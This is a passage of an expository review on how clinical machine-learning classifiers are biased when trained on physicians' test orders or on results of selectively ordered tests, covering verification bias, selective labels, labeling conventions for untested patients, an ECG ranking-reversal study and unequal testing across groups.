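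In Goldberg's table, averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, but a formula that added and subtracted five of the same scores reached 0.44. The psychologists' average evidently gave the scores the wrong weights, and copying it would not correct them. Similarly, much of the information that helped predict heart attack test results had no detectable relation to whom physicians tested, so a classifier trained on their decisions would probably make little use of it.

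How a hospital uses the score matters too. *Transcendence* (2024), a study of models trained on chess games, proves that a model that reproduces the average of its experts' choices can outperform the best expert only by favouring its top choice, rather than picking moves in the same proportions as the experts. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the example for any given position.

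Suppose 70% of physicians would order a test for a certain type of patient, and a classifier trained to predict the order gives these patients a score of 0.7. A program that ordered the test at random for 70% of these patients would do no better than the average physician. A program that ordered it whenever the score exceeded 0.5 would test all of them. This would correct the omissions of the other 30% of physicians if the patients need the test, but would extend the majority's mistake to every patient if they do not.

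### Checking a ferritin model against patients' charts

In reflex testing, a laboratory adds a second test to a blood sample depending on the result of the first. Laboratories normally use simple rules, such as adding a thyroid hormone test if another thyroid result is high. *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols* describes an attempt to replace such rules for ferritin with a model that predicts whether physicians would order the test.

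The data were 288,427 outpatient blood counts from Massachusetts General Hospital and its health centres. The label was 1 if the patient had a ferritin test at the same time or within 30 days, which happened for 12.2% of the counts. The researchers withheld other recent test results, partly because physicians tend to order iron tests together, so the model could have predicted the ferritin order from the other orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe this as looking over the physician's shoulder.

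The model's AUROC was 0.731. The most sensitive rule the researchers tried flagged patients with low values on either of two red blood cell measures. It caught 51% of the blood counts that physicians followed with a ferritin test, but also flagged 37% of the others. When set to catch 51% as well, the model flagged only about 20% of the others. One of its most useful inputs was whether the patient had had a ferritin test in the previous two years. The researchers suggest that this partly reflects a history of iron deficiency and partly a physician's habit of ordering the test often.

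These measures count every disagreement with the physician as the model's error. To find out whether that was fair, the researchers randomly drew 20 of the 200 most extreme disagreements in each direction. A pathologist read each patient's records and judged whether the patient should have had the test.

| Pathologist's view of the test | High score, no test | Low score, test done |
|---|---|---|
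| Indicated | 10 | 1 |
| Possibly indicated | 2 | 4 |
| Probably not indicated | 3 | 4 |
| Not indicated | 5 | 11 |

The pathologist agreed with the model in 27 of the 40 cases, if "possibly indicated" counts in favour of testing. Some tests were missing through oversight, as when the notes mentioned a plan to test ferritin but the physician ordered only other iron tests. A model trained to predict physicians' orders should correct this sort of lapse.

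The review is weaker evidence about the model's ordinary disagreements with physicians, because it covered only the most extreme ones. Both pathologists who took part were also among the study's authors. The review also could not detect errors that the model shares with physicians. If physicians habitually fail to test some group that needs it, the model gives those patients low scores too, and their cases are never reviewed because the model and the physicians agree. The researchers acknowledge that the model would produce ideal ordering only if current ordering were ideal.

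### Ordering tests for children at triage

A medical directive lets a nurse order a test before a physician sees the patient. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022) wanted software to do this for six tests, including urine dipsticks and forearm X-rays, at a children's hospital in Toronto. They trained their models on physicians' final diagnoses rather than their orders, because physicians' differing habits make orders a noisy label. They then mapped each predicted diagnosis to a test, so that a predicted wrist fracture, for example, would trigger an X-ray.

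This reduces the influence of the order without removing it, because a child with a fracture is unlikely to be diagnosed without an X-ray. The researchers also used the order when they evaluated the models. They counted a prediction as correct if the child had either the diagnosis or just the test, reasoning that a negative X-ray after a hard fall is also useful.

The data covered 77,219 visits over one year. The best models were neural networks, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.99. Among children whom the urine model flagged, 91% had a urine test or an associated diagnosis, but only 11% of the urine tests physicians ordered led to such a diagnosis. The 91% therefore mostly measures agreement with physicians about whom to test, and doesn't show how many of the flagged children were ill. A flagged child who had neither the test nor the diagnosis counted as a false alarm, even if a test would have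 found something.

Singh and colleagues set high cut-offs to limit needless tests, so for some tests the models missed most of the children who had them. At these cut-offs, the models would catch about 5,900 cases, or at most 7.6% of visits. They suggest that the system could streamline care for 22.3% of patients, but that figure counts everyone who had at least one of the six tests, including those the models would miss. The children the models catch could benefit considerably, because physicians ordered the tests an average of 165 minutes after triage.

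### Recommending orders across a hospital

Other systems predict many kinds of order at once. *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a recommender at Stanford University Hospital modelled on Amazon's "customers who bought A also bought B". For every pair of items in the records, such as a diagnosis and a drug, it counts how many patients had both within 24 hours. It then ranks 1,270 possible orders for a new patient by how strongly past patients' records link each one to the new patient's first few items.

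In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave 34 physicians five simulated emergency cases and randomised whether the recommender was available. Its suggestions included 59% of the relevant orders (recall), compared with 41% for manual searches. Of the orders it suggested, 25% were relevant (precision), compared with 17% for manual searches. Physicians spent about the same time on each case with or without the recommender, but placed more orders with it (17.1 compared with 15.8).

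Those extra orders may have been useful reminders or needless additions, and the trial did not measure effects on patients. If a hospital later retrains the recommender on orders that physicians placed with its help, the recommender's suggestions become part of the label. Physicians could then order a test more often because the recommender suggested it, which would lead the recommender to suggest it even more.

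Agreement with physicians is a poor basis for comparing such software with expert-written checklists. *ClinicNet*, another order recommender, predicted clinicians' orders more accurately than hospital committees' checklists did. But committees write checklists to change what clinicians order, so a good checklist may match current orders poorly.

### When disagreement counts as an error

Suppose physicians test 40 of 100 patients. An expert panel that reviewed all the records would find that 30 patients needed the test, including 24 whom the physicians tested. A program that selected only the 30 who needed it would agree with the physicians about 78 patients, the 24 both would test and the 54 neither would. Its accuracy measured against the orders would be 78%, lower than the 100% scored by a program that copied all 22 of the physicians' mistakes.

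Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026) use this kind of scoring in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*. They labeled a visit 1 if the patient had any of 20 common laboratory tests, which happened in 59.3% of a national sample of 13,115 adult emergency visits in the US. The best models combined details such as age and vital signs with the text of the patient's complaint, and reached an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers state that they did not assess whether the tests were appropriate, but they suggest that a low score could prompt a physician to reconsider a routine or defensive order. However, a low score means only that physicians seldom test such patients. If many physicians order a useless test defensively, the score will be high and won't prompt them to reconsider.

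Islam, Poly and colleagues (2021), in *Deep into Laboratory*, conclude that their model can predict "appropriate" tests. It predicted which of 315 tests appeared on 1.46 million Taiwanese prescriptions, using the patient's age, sex, diseases and drugs. Every prescription included at least one test, so the model had no examples of a physician deciding to order none. Its AUROC was 0.98 with all the tests pooled and averaged 0.94 across the separate tests. The pooled figure is flattering because a model can raise it by learning which tests are common. A program that ignored the patient and scored each test by its overall frequency could do well on the pooled measure, but would average 0.5 across the separate tests.

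Islam and colleagues scored the model by AUROC, which counted any suggested test that the physician hadn't ordered as a mistake. But when they looked at individual patients, they defended these extra tests. For a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, the model suggested two extra tests, and they found good reasons for both. They may be right about that patient, but a few examples can't show how often the physician or the model was right.

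Some researchers use a standard other than past orders. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* compares the algorithm's suggestions with actual orders, but it also reports a survey asking specialists in children's hormonal disorders whether the suggestions were clinically appropriate. A Belgian trial with 280 general practitioners, *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering*, tested order sets based on medical evidence rather than on physicians' habits. It measured appropriateness, the number of tests and diagnostic errors, so the software could score well by changing what physicians ordered.

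The same choice arises with language models. A researcher can give a model a patient's notes, ask which tests it would order, and compare its answer with the recorded orders. A general-purpose model may disagree with a hospital's physicians because it reasons worse or better than they do, or because it lacks the information that the ward routinely does certain blood tests every morning. Further training on the hospital's records would teach it the routine and raise its agreement with the recorded orders, even if its judgment about who needed a test stayed the same. Experts reviewing the disagreements could distinguish these explanations, as long as they did not know which list came from the physician.

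### Models that predict the next event

Some models learn to predict orders although nobody chose orders as the label. RAVEN, which predicts the events of a patient's next visit, is a 2026 example. For such a model, the probability of a positive test result has two factors:

P(positive result recorded | x) = P(T = 1 | x) × P(positive | T = 1, x)

Suppose one patient has a 50% chance of being tested and a 10% chance of a positive result if tested. Another has a 10% chance of being tested and a 50% chance of a positive result if tested. Both have a 5% chance of a recorded positive result, so a model that predicts records perfectly gives them the same score, even though physicians may be overlooking the second patient.

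Training of this kind also counts disagreement with the physician as error. A model is penalized for giving a high probability to a test that the physician did not order, even if the patient needed it. Developers who want to find missed diagnoses could at least have the model estimate the two factors separately, although its estimate of the second would still be based only on patients whom physicians chose to test.

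### How models of practice go out of date

A classifier trained on orders can become less accurate even if diseases and patients stay the same, because physicians change their practice. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues measured this by training their recommender on different years and testing it on patients admitted to the same hospital in 2013. It used the first four hours of each patient's record to predict orders over the next 24 hours. In the table, weighted recall is the share of actual orders that appeared among its top ten suggestions, with rarer orders counting for more.

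| Measure | Trained on 2009 | Trained on 2012 | Trained on all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 10,727 | 12,503 | 34,812 |
| AUROC | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| Top ten suggestions that physicians ordered | 29.8% | 36.8% | 35.4% |
| Weighted recall | 2.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |

The AUROC barely fell with older data, probably because common orders such as basic blood tests stay common and are easy to rank above rare ones. The weighted recall fell much more. Adding three older years to the 2012 data nearly tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse.

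Practice changed much more for some conditions than for others. The researchers compared the orders most closely linked to each diagnosis in 2009 and 2012, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Planned chemotherapy scored 0.67, since the drugs and the treatments for their side effects had hardly changed. Pneumonia scored 0.35. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, physicians often tested pneumonia patients for influenza, and by 2012 those orders had dropped down the list.

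Physicians ordered fewer influenza tests because the risk of influenza had fallen, so their lower suspicion was justified. Other changes in ordering had nothing to do with suspicion. The hospital replaced one type of respiratory virus panel with another, so a model trained on the older orders would suggest a test that physicians could no longer request. About a third of the people placing orders also left each year, and their replacements may have had different thresholds for ordering a test.

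New guidelines have a similar effect. Suppose physicians used to test 20% of a certain type of patient and a new guideline raises this to 60%. A classifier trained before the change still gives these patients a score of 0.2, and it will look well calibrated if tested on old records. Singh and colleagues tested their models on the most recent part of their data for this reason, but with only one year of records they could not measure how quickly performance would decline or how often the models would need retraining.

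Retraining on recent orders would make the classifier agree with the physicians again, and it would do this equally well whether they had adopted a better guideline or had begun ordering a needless test.

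## Classifiers trained on the results of ordered tests

Developers who want to predict disease rather than physicians' decisions often use test results as the label. If physicians keep testing a type of patient who turns out to be healthy, a classifier trained on orders repeats their error by giving such patients high scores, while one trained on results learns to give them low scores. But untested patients have no results, so developers must decide how to handle them.

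### Verification bias

Medical researchers faced this problem long before machine learning, when they tried to measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests. To calculate a test's sensitivity, they need to know which patients have the disease. They usually find out with a second, more reliable procedure called the reference standard. For the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, the reference standard is a biopsy. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, physicians recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers have little information about cancer in other men.

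Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests were introduced with optimism but later proved valueless. They reviewed a series of investigations and identified two problems that could make a test look better than it was. Researchers might include too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients, or they might fail to keep the diagnosis independent of the test. The diagnosis can depend on the test if, for example, physicians order the reference standard mainly for patients who test positive. The resulting error is now usually called verification bias. Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983 and proposed a correction.

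Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, take a new test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Physicians then order the reference standard for 90% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative.

| Result of the new test | Sick | Healthy | Sick and verified | Healthy and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

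Researchers who analysed only the verified patients would calculate a sensitivity of 97% (72 of 74) and a false-positive rate of 50% (81 of 162). They would think that the test missed almost nobody and raised far more false alarms than it does.

The predictive value, which is the share of patients with a given test result who have the disease, is correct. Among patients who test positive, 47% have the disease, whether researchers count everyone (80 of 170) or only the verified (72 of 153). But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) notes that this holds only if nothing except the test result affects who gets the reference standard. If physicians also consider other information about the patient when deciding who gets it, the predictive values change too.

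A classifier's score is a kind of predictive value: it estimates the share of patients with the same recorded information, x, who have the disease. If physicians use only x to decide whom to test, that share is the same among tested patients as among all patients with that x. If they also use private information, z, that isn't in the record, the two shares can differ, and a classifier trained on tested patients can learn the wrong one.

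Verification bias was common in early studies, and researchers often overlooked it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Other reviews found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals and in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

Researchers often can't confirm the diagnosis in every patient. De Groot and colleagues give the example of scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer, where a surgeon can biopsy only the spots that the scan highlights. They also note that doctors now consider it unethical to perform angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, on patients at low risk of a pulmonary embolism. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, a recent study of hospital patients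 tested for hidden blood in the stool, 71% of those with a positive test had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative one.

Verification bias also affects AI models. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that this was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covered. Generally, only lumps that surgeons had removed had a confirmed diagnosis. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on such patients probably look better than they would in practice.

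### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty in machine learning, with bail as one example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. Anyone comparing a program's predictions with the judge's decisions therefore has no outcome for defendants who stayed in jail.

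Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that verification depends only on the result of the test under study. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed for decisions that also depend on private information, such as a judge's impression of a defendant in court.

The problem persists. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system were "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

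The comparison with bail is imperfect because an untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, whereas a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date. A serious disease may also become apparent later, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer could look for missed heart attacks in the month after an emergency visit.

### Two ways to label untested patients

The risk of disease among patients with the same recorded information can be split between those who had the test and those who didn't:

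P(Y = 1 | x) = P(T = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1) + P(T = 0 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, T = 0)

The records show how many of these patients had the test and how many of the tests were positive. The last factor, the risk among untested patients, is unknown. If physicians tested 20% of a group and 30% of the tests were positive, the group's risk could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others are sick, to 86%, if all of them are. (This assumes a perfectly accurate test, as do the other examples below.)

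Under the untested-as-negative rule, developers label every untested patient as free of the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, write this label as Y for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one. A classifier trained on it learns

P(T = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1)

As with RAVEN's predictions of positive results, the score falls if physicians test a type of patient less often, even if those patients are just as sick.

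Models that predict sepsis and hospital-acquired infections commonly count untested patients as negative. Many definitions of sepsis rely on laboratory tests, so untested patients are negative by definition. Chang and colleagues explain that researchers usually defend this rule on practical grounds, because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients who have the test. Their paper mainly concerns what happens when physicians test some groups less than others at the same risk.

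The other convention is to drop untested patients from the training data, so the classifier learns only the second factor, P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1). *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) lists several published models of this kind, including models that predict COVID-19 test results and the diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's first risk model was also trained only on tested patients.

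Each convention makes an assumption about the unknown risk among untested patients. Labeling them negative sets their risk to zero, which is nearly right if physicians miss very few cases. Dropping them from the training data and then applying the classifier to them assumes that they have the same risk as tested patients with the same x, which is right if physicians chose whom to test using x alone, or at random.

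Tested-only training has a further problem if physicians never test some kinds of patient. Standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples assume that everyone had some chance of being included. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts consistently rule out the easiest cases, so those cases never appear in the labelled data. If no physician in a hospital orders a heart scan for a healthy 20-year-old with a bruised rib, a classifier trained on scan results has no examples of such a patient and has to extrapolate from the patients whom physicians did scan, who were older or had more worrying symptoms.

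### An example with typical and atypical patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have the typical symptoms of a disease and another 1,000 have atypical symptoms. In each group, 100 patients are sick. Physicians test a random 80% of the typical group. In the atypical group, they decide whom to test using a bedside sign that isn't among the classifier's inputs, and they test 60% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

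| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients tested | 80 | 60 |
| Healthy patients tested | 720 | 90 |
| Sick patients untested | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy patients untested | 180 | 810 |
| **Score if untested count as negative** | 8% | 6% |
| **Score if untested are dropped** | 10% | 40% |
| **True risk, all patients** | 10% | 10% |
| **True risk, untested patients** | 10% | 4.7% |

The classifier trained on tested patients gives atypical patients a score of 40%. That score is correct for the atypical patients whom physicians tested, because the bedside sign led physicians to many of the sick ones. But it's far too high for those they left untested, whose risk is 4.7%. If a hospital used the classifier to look for missed cases among untested patients, it would start with the atypical ones, although the typical ones are about twice as likely to be sick.

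A developer who evaluated this classifier only on tested patients would see an AUROC of 0.66 and miss that it would be 0.42 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) shows that this kind of evaluation can also underestimate performance, because a classifier can perform worse on patients who have labels than on the whole population.

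The untested-as-negative classifier ranks the two groups in the right order for finding missed cases only because physicians tested so many of the typical patients. If they had tested 50% of the typical patients at random instead of 80%, that group's score would have dropped to 5%, below the atypical patients' 6%. The risk among untested patients would still have been 10% in the typical group and 4.7% in the atypical group.

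The risk the classifier should estimate depends on when the hospital will use it. Before a physician has seen the patients, both groups have a 10% risk and should get the same score. After physicians have decided whom to test, the relevant risk for the remaining patients is the one in the last row. Neither convention gives the right risk in both situations.

### Breast cancer risk and age

Balachandar and colleagues compared the two conventions on data from the UK Biobank, a large research database. They tried to predict breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under from seven characteristics, including age, genetic risk and previous biopsies. A woman counted as tested if she had a mammogram during a ten-year period. About half of the women did, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with cancer.

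The classifier trained only on tested women learned that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls sharply, which contradicts what researchers know about the disease. The UK invites all women for breast screening from age 50, and mammograms are unusual before then. The youngest women in the data were still under 50 at the end of the ten years, so those who had a mammogram probably had a particular reason, such as a lump or a family history. Many of the older women reached 50 and received a routine invitation. The classifier's inputs included a woman's age but not the reason for her test. More flexible models learned the same implausible trend, so the first model's simplicity did not cause it.

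The classifier trained with untested women labeled as negative learned a plausible age trend, perhaps partly because its score includes the chance of having a mammogram, which rises as women approach 50. If so, the trend's direction is right partly because of the screening policy, and the same classifier could learn a different trend in a country that starts screening at 40.

Balachandar and colleagues also built a model that allows for unrecorded reasons for testing and uses the known frequency of the disease. It performed slightly better than the untested-as-negative classifier, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.60, among both tested women and untested women who came to a later visit. But with either model, untested women in the highest-scoring fifth were 2.5 times as likely to be diagnosed later as those in the lowest fifth.

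### Disease that the input cannot reveal

In the typical and atypical example, the classifier could at least tell the two groups apart. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines what happens when some cases of a disease leave no trace in the information a classifier receives. The paper uses ECGs and acute coronary syndrome, which has several forms. Some heart attacks cause ST elevation on the ECG. But unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood and troponin tests don't detect any damage, can occur with a normal ECG.

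In this model, the disease has a detectable kind and an undetectable kind, and a patient with either has Y = 1. The probability of the detectable kind depends on the ECG, while the undetectable kind is equally common whatever the ECG looks like. In the whole population, the undetectable kind makes prediction harder but doesn't change how patients rank by risk, because it adds the same amount to every patient's risk.

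This changes when physicians decide whom to test. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets no catheterisation unless something else is worrying, such as his symptoms or a blood test. The patients with normal ECGs who do have the procedure are therefore unusually likely to have the undetectable kind. Among patients with a given ECG, let a be the share whom physicians test if they have the undetectable kind, and b the share if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of undetectable disease (the number of patients with it for each patient without it) become:

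- Among tested patients: original odds × a/b
- Among untested patients: original odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

If physicians are better than chance at spotting disease that the ECG doesn't show, they test a larger fraction of patients with the disease (a) than of patients without it (b). Compared with all patients who have the same ECG, the odds of disease are then higher among tested patients, by a factor of a/b, and lower among untested ones. When the ECG is normal, physicians have little other reason to test, so b is small and a/b can be very large. When the ECG is alarming, they test nearly everyone, so a and b are almost equal and the odds among tested patients hardly change.

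Schubert and colleagues built a simulation that puts numbers on this. A bedside sign appears in 90% of patients with undetectable disease and 10% of the others. Physicians test 90% of patients with the sign. They test between 5% and 90% of patients without it, depending on how abnormal the ECG is. When undetectable disease accounts for 70% of all cases, 31.8% of patients have it. For a completely normal ECG, a is 0.815 and b is 0.135, so the odds rise from 0.47 to 2.8 among tested patients and fall to 0.10 among untested ones. Adding the detectable kind gives the following total risks:

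| ECG | All patients | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely normal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A classifier trained on the tested patients would predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with the most abnormal ECGs. Among untested patients, however, those with the most abnormal ECGs have four times the risk of those with a normal one.

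The researchers then varied how strongly testing depended on the ECG and the bedside sign, from random to fully targeted. They calculated the ideal score for tested patients directly from the simulation's probabilities, so errors in training could not affect the result. This score ranked untested patients slightly better when testing was mildly targeted than when it was random, because physicians had already found some of the undetectable cases. As testing became more targeted, the score's AUROC among untested patients fell sharply, passing below 0.5 a little over halfway along the scale and reaching 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. A score for the detectable kind alone remained informative throughout.

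When testing was fully targeted, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once the share of undetectable disease reached about 35–40%. Neither selective testing nor undetectable disease reversed the ranking on its own.

The simulated hospital is far from realistic. About 45% of its patients have the disease, and physicians test 63% of them when testing is fully targeted. The simulation proves that the ranking can reverse even if a classifier estimates risk among tested patients perfectly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

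### Why weighting by recorded information fails

A common remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the people it underrepresents. A developer can use x to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, then give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones.

In the earlier example, physicians tested 150 of the 1,000 atypical patients, so each tested patient would stand for 5.67 untested ones (850/150). The 60 sick patients would count as 340 and the 90 healthy ones as 510. The share of sick patients would still be 40%, because every patient with the same x gets the same weight. If the developer somehow knew that physicians had tested 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, each sick patient would count as 0.67 and each healthy one as 9. The weighted totals would then be 40 sick and 810 healthy patients, which gives the correct risk of 4.7% among the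 untested.

Schubert and colleagues found the same in ten repetitions of their simulation, each with 30,000 patients for training and another 30,000 for evaluation. The classifier's AUROC among untested patients was 0.378 both without weights and with weights based on the ECG alone. It rose to 0.638 with weights that also used the bedside sign. In the breast cancer data, weighting tested women by their recorded information also did not remove the implausible age trend.

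Training on the detectable kind of disease also gave an AUROC of 0.638, without requiring knowledge of the bedside sign. This approach needs labels that distinguish the two kinds, and its scores underestimate total risk because they leave out the undetectable cases.

### Heart patients with and without catheterisation

The researchers looked for the same reversal in two sets of hospital data. The first came from an urban academic hospital's emergency department. It included 2,437 visits followed by a catheterisation within ten days, and 65,854 followed by neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers took three ECG foundation models, neural networks that other teams had already trained on large collections of ECGs, and trained them further on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery.

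The second set came from a hospital in Chongqing, China. Every patient in it had undergone coronary angiography, and the records distinguished between forms of the disease. The researchers trained a separate model to recognise each form and then applied all the models to the emergency patients.

No one knows which untested patients had a blockage, so the researchers checked the scores against adverse events within 30 days, such as heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. The table gives the AUROCs.

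| Model, or form of disease it was trained on | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | Adverse events, untested patients | Deaths, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on emergency patients** | | | |
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |
| **Trained on Chongqing patients** | | | |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
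| Acute blockage of an artery (occlusion) | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.654 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 | 0.332 |

All three models trained on catheterised emergency patients did well on such patients but worse than chance on untested patients, so a hospital looking for overlooked patients would have done better to choose at random than to use one of the models.

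A developer who evaluated the models only on tested patients would have chosen the wrong one. Those three models had the highest AUROCs among catheterised patients, followed by the model for any acute coronary syndrome, but none of the four was useful among untested patients. The occlusion model performed best among untested patients, although it looked mediocre among catheterised ones. When the researchers sorted untested patients into ten equal groups by the occlusion model's score, the rate of adverse events rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring group to 30.5% in the highest. When they sorted by the unstable angina model's score, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring group to 5.7% in the highest.

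The model for any acute coronary syndrome produced a U-shaped curve, with more events at both ends than in the middle. Schubert and colleagues think it had learned both the real signs of a heart attack and the misleading association between harmless-looking ECGs and disease. Unstable angina made up 70% of the cases they trained it on, well above the share at which the simulated ranking reversed. But unstable angina may be partly detectable. The model trained to recognise it had an AUROC of 0.618 for that diagnosis among other Chongqing patients, although selective testing could also have produced some of that performance.

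### How much of the reversal is due to testing

ECGFlow's drop from 0.740 to 0.381 combines two changes. The evaluation moved from tested to untested patients, and the outcome changed from a stent or bypass to an adverse event. De Groot and colleagues call using different reference standards for different patients "differential verification" and warn against treating the results as interchangeable.

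For the Chongqing models, Schubert and colleagues also report how well the scores predicted adverse events among catheterised patients, so the tested and untested groups can be compared on the same type of outcome. The unstable angina model had an AUROC of 0.402 among the tested and 0.310 among the untested, so it ranked patients the wrong way round even in the tested group. The occlusion model improved from 0.633 among the tested to 0.709 among the untested, and the model for any acute coronary syndrome fell from 0.573 to 0.517. These shifts are in the direction that the theory predicts, but they're much smaller than the headline drop. Catheterisation also often leads to treatment, which can prevent adverse events, so the two groups still aren't fully comparable.

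The unstable angina model's results also have a simpler possible explanation. The researchers trained it to separate unstable angina from everything else in the Chongqing data, including heart attacks, which made up 23% of its negative examples. It may have learned to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, and patients with these ECGs are more likely to have adverse events. This can't explain the results for the three models trained on emergency patients, because their positive examples included heart attack patients who received a stent.

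Adverse events are also an imperfect stand-in for missed disease because, as Schubert and colleagues point out, many missed cases never lead to one and many events have other causes. The measure is particularly ill-suited to evaluating a model for unstable angina, which by definition has not caused heart damage that troponin can detect. Even a perfect detector of unstable angina might get a low AUROC if most of the patients it flagged recovered without an event.

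The untested patients in this study were also much sicker than one would expect if physicians had merely overlooked a few blockages. Adverse events followed 12.7% of their visits, compared with 1.1% among untested patients in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, which excluded patients with signs of heart damage during the visit and included many who never had an ECG. Some of the events in the newer study therefore probably occurred in patients whose physicians knew about the heart damage and had a reason not to order a catheterisation. The low AUROCs show that the models can't identify which untested patients are in danger, but are weaker evidence that they can't find missed blockages.

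### Choosing what to predict

Schubert and colleagues recommend training on forms of disease that the input can reveal, and evaluating the model on patients outside the tested group whenever possible. They expect the same problem with mammograms. An early form of breast cancer often appears as small calcium deposits, but invasive lobular carcinoma can be invisible on a mammogram, so doctors find it through other scans or an examination. A model trained on all biopsy-confirmed cancers could learn to associate some normal-looking mammograms with cancer, because the women who had a biopsy despite such a mammogram had another warning sign.

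If the label is restricted to detectable disease, such as blocked arteries, an ECG model trained on it will give low scores to many patients with unstable angina. A doctor reassured by a low score could send them home. To find these patients, a model would need some of the information that made physicians suspicious, such as symptoms and blood tests.

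## Unequal testing of patients at equal risk

Physicians may test one group of patients less often than another even when both are equally likely to be ill. Labeling untested patients as negative then makes the less-tested group look healthier than it is. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that such a label may "record undertesting rather than disease".

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick. If physicians test 80 of the sick patients in one group and 50 in the other, the recorded rates of disease are 8% and 5%. A classifier that can tell the groups apart learns to give the less-tested group lower scores. Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which physicians who trust the low scores order even fewer tests for that group.

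### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for any difference between two groups in the share of patients tested:

P(T = 1 | group 0) ≠ P(T = 1 | group 1)

Undertesting is a difference between patients at the same risk. If r is a patient's risk of disease given the recorded information x, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, group 0) − P(T = 1 | r, group 1)) dr > 0

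The integral adds up the gaps at every level of risk where physicians test group 0 more. The "max" stops gaps in the other direction from cancelling them. Each group can therefore count as undertested relative to the other, for example if physicians test low-risk men more than low-risk women but high-risk women more than high-risk men.

Testing rates can differ between groups without unequal testing of patients at equal risk, and vice versa. Suppose every patient has a risk of 1% or 10%, and the higher risk applies to 20% of group A and 50% of group B. If physicians test 10% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk patients in both groups, they test 20% of A and 35% of B, even though patients at equal risk are equally likely to be tested. If physicians instead test only 30% of the high-risk patients in B, they test 20% of each group, but a high-risk patient in B is half as likely to be tested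 as one in A.

The definition of undertesting depends on the recorded information capturing a patient's risk. Chang and colleagues assume that this information, x, contains every direct cause of the disease. If physicians also act on information that isn't recorded, two patients with the same recorded risk may differ in real risk, and apparent undertesting may be good judgment.

### When a classifier ranks one group less well

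Chang and colleagues asked when unequal testing would make a classifier rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. They compared the AUROC within each group. They also calculated the chance that a random sick patient from one group scores above a random healthy patient from the other, then swapped the groups and compared the two results. This second comparison can reveal a classifier that ranks patients well within each group but places too many sick members of one group below healthy members of the other.

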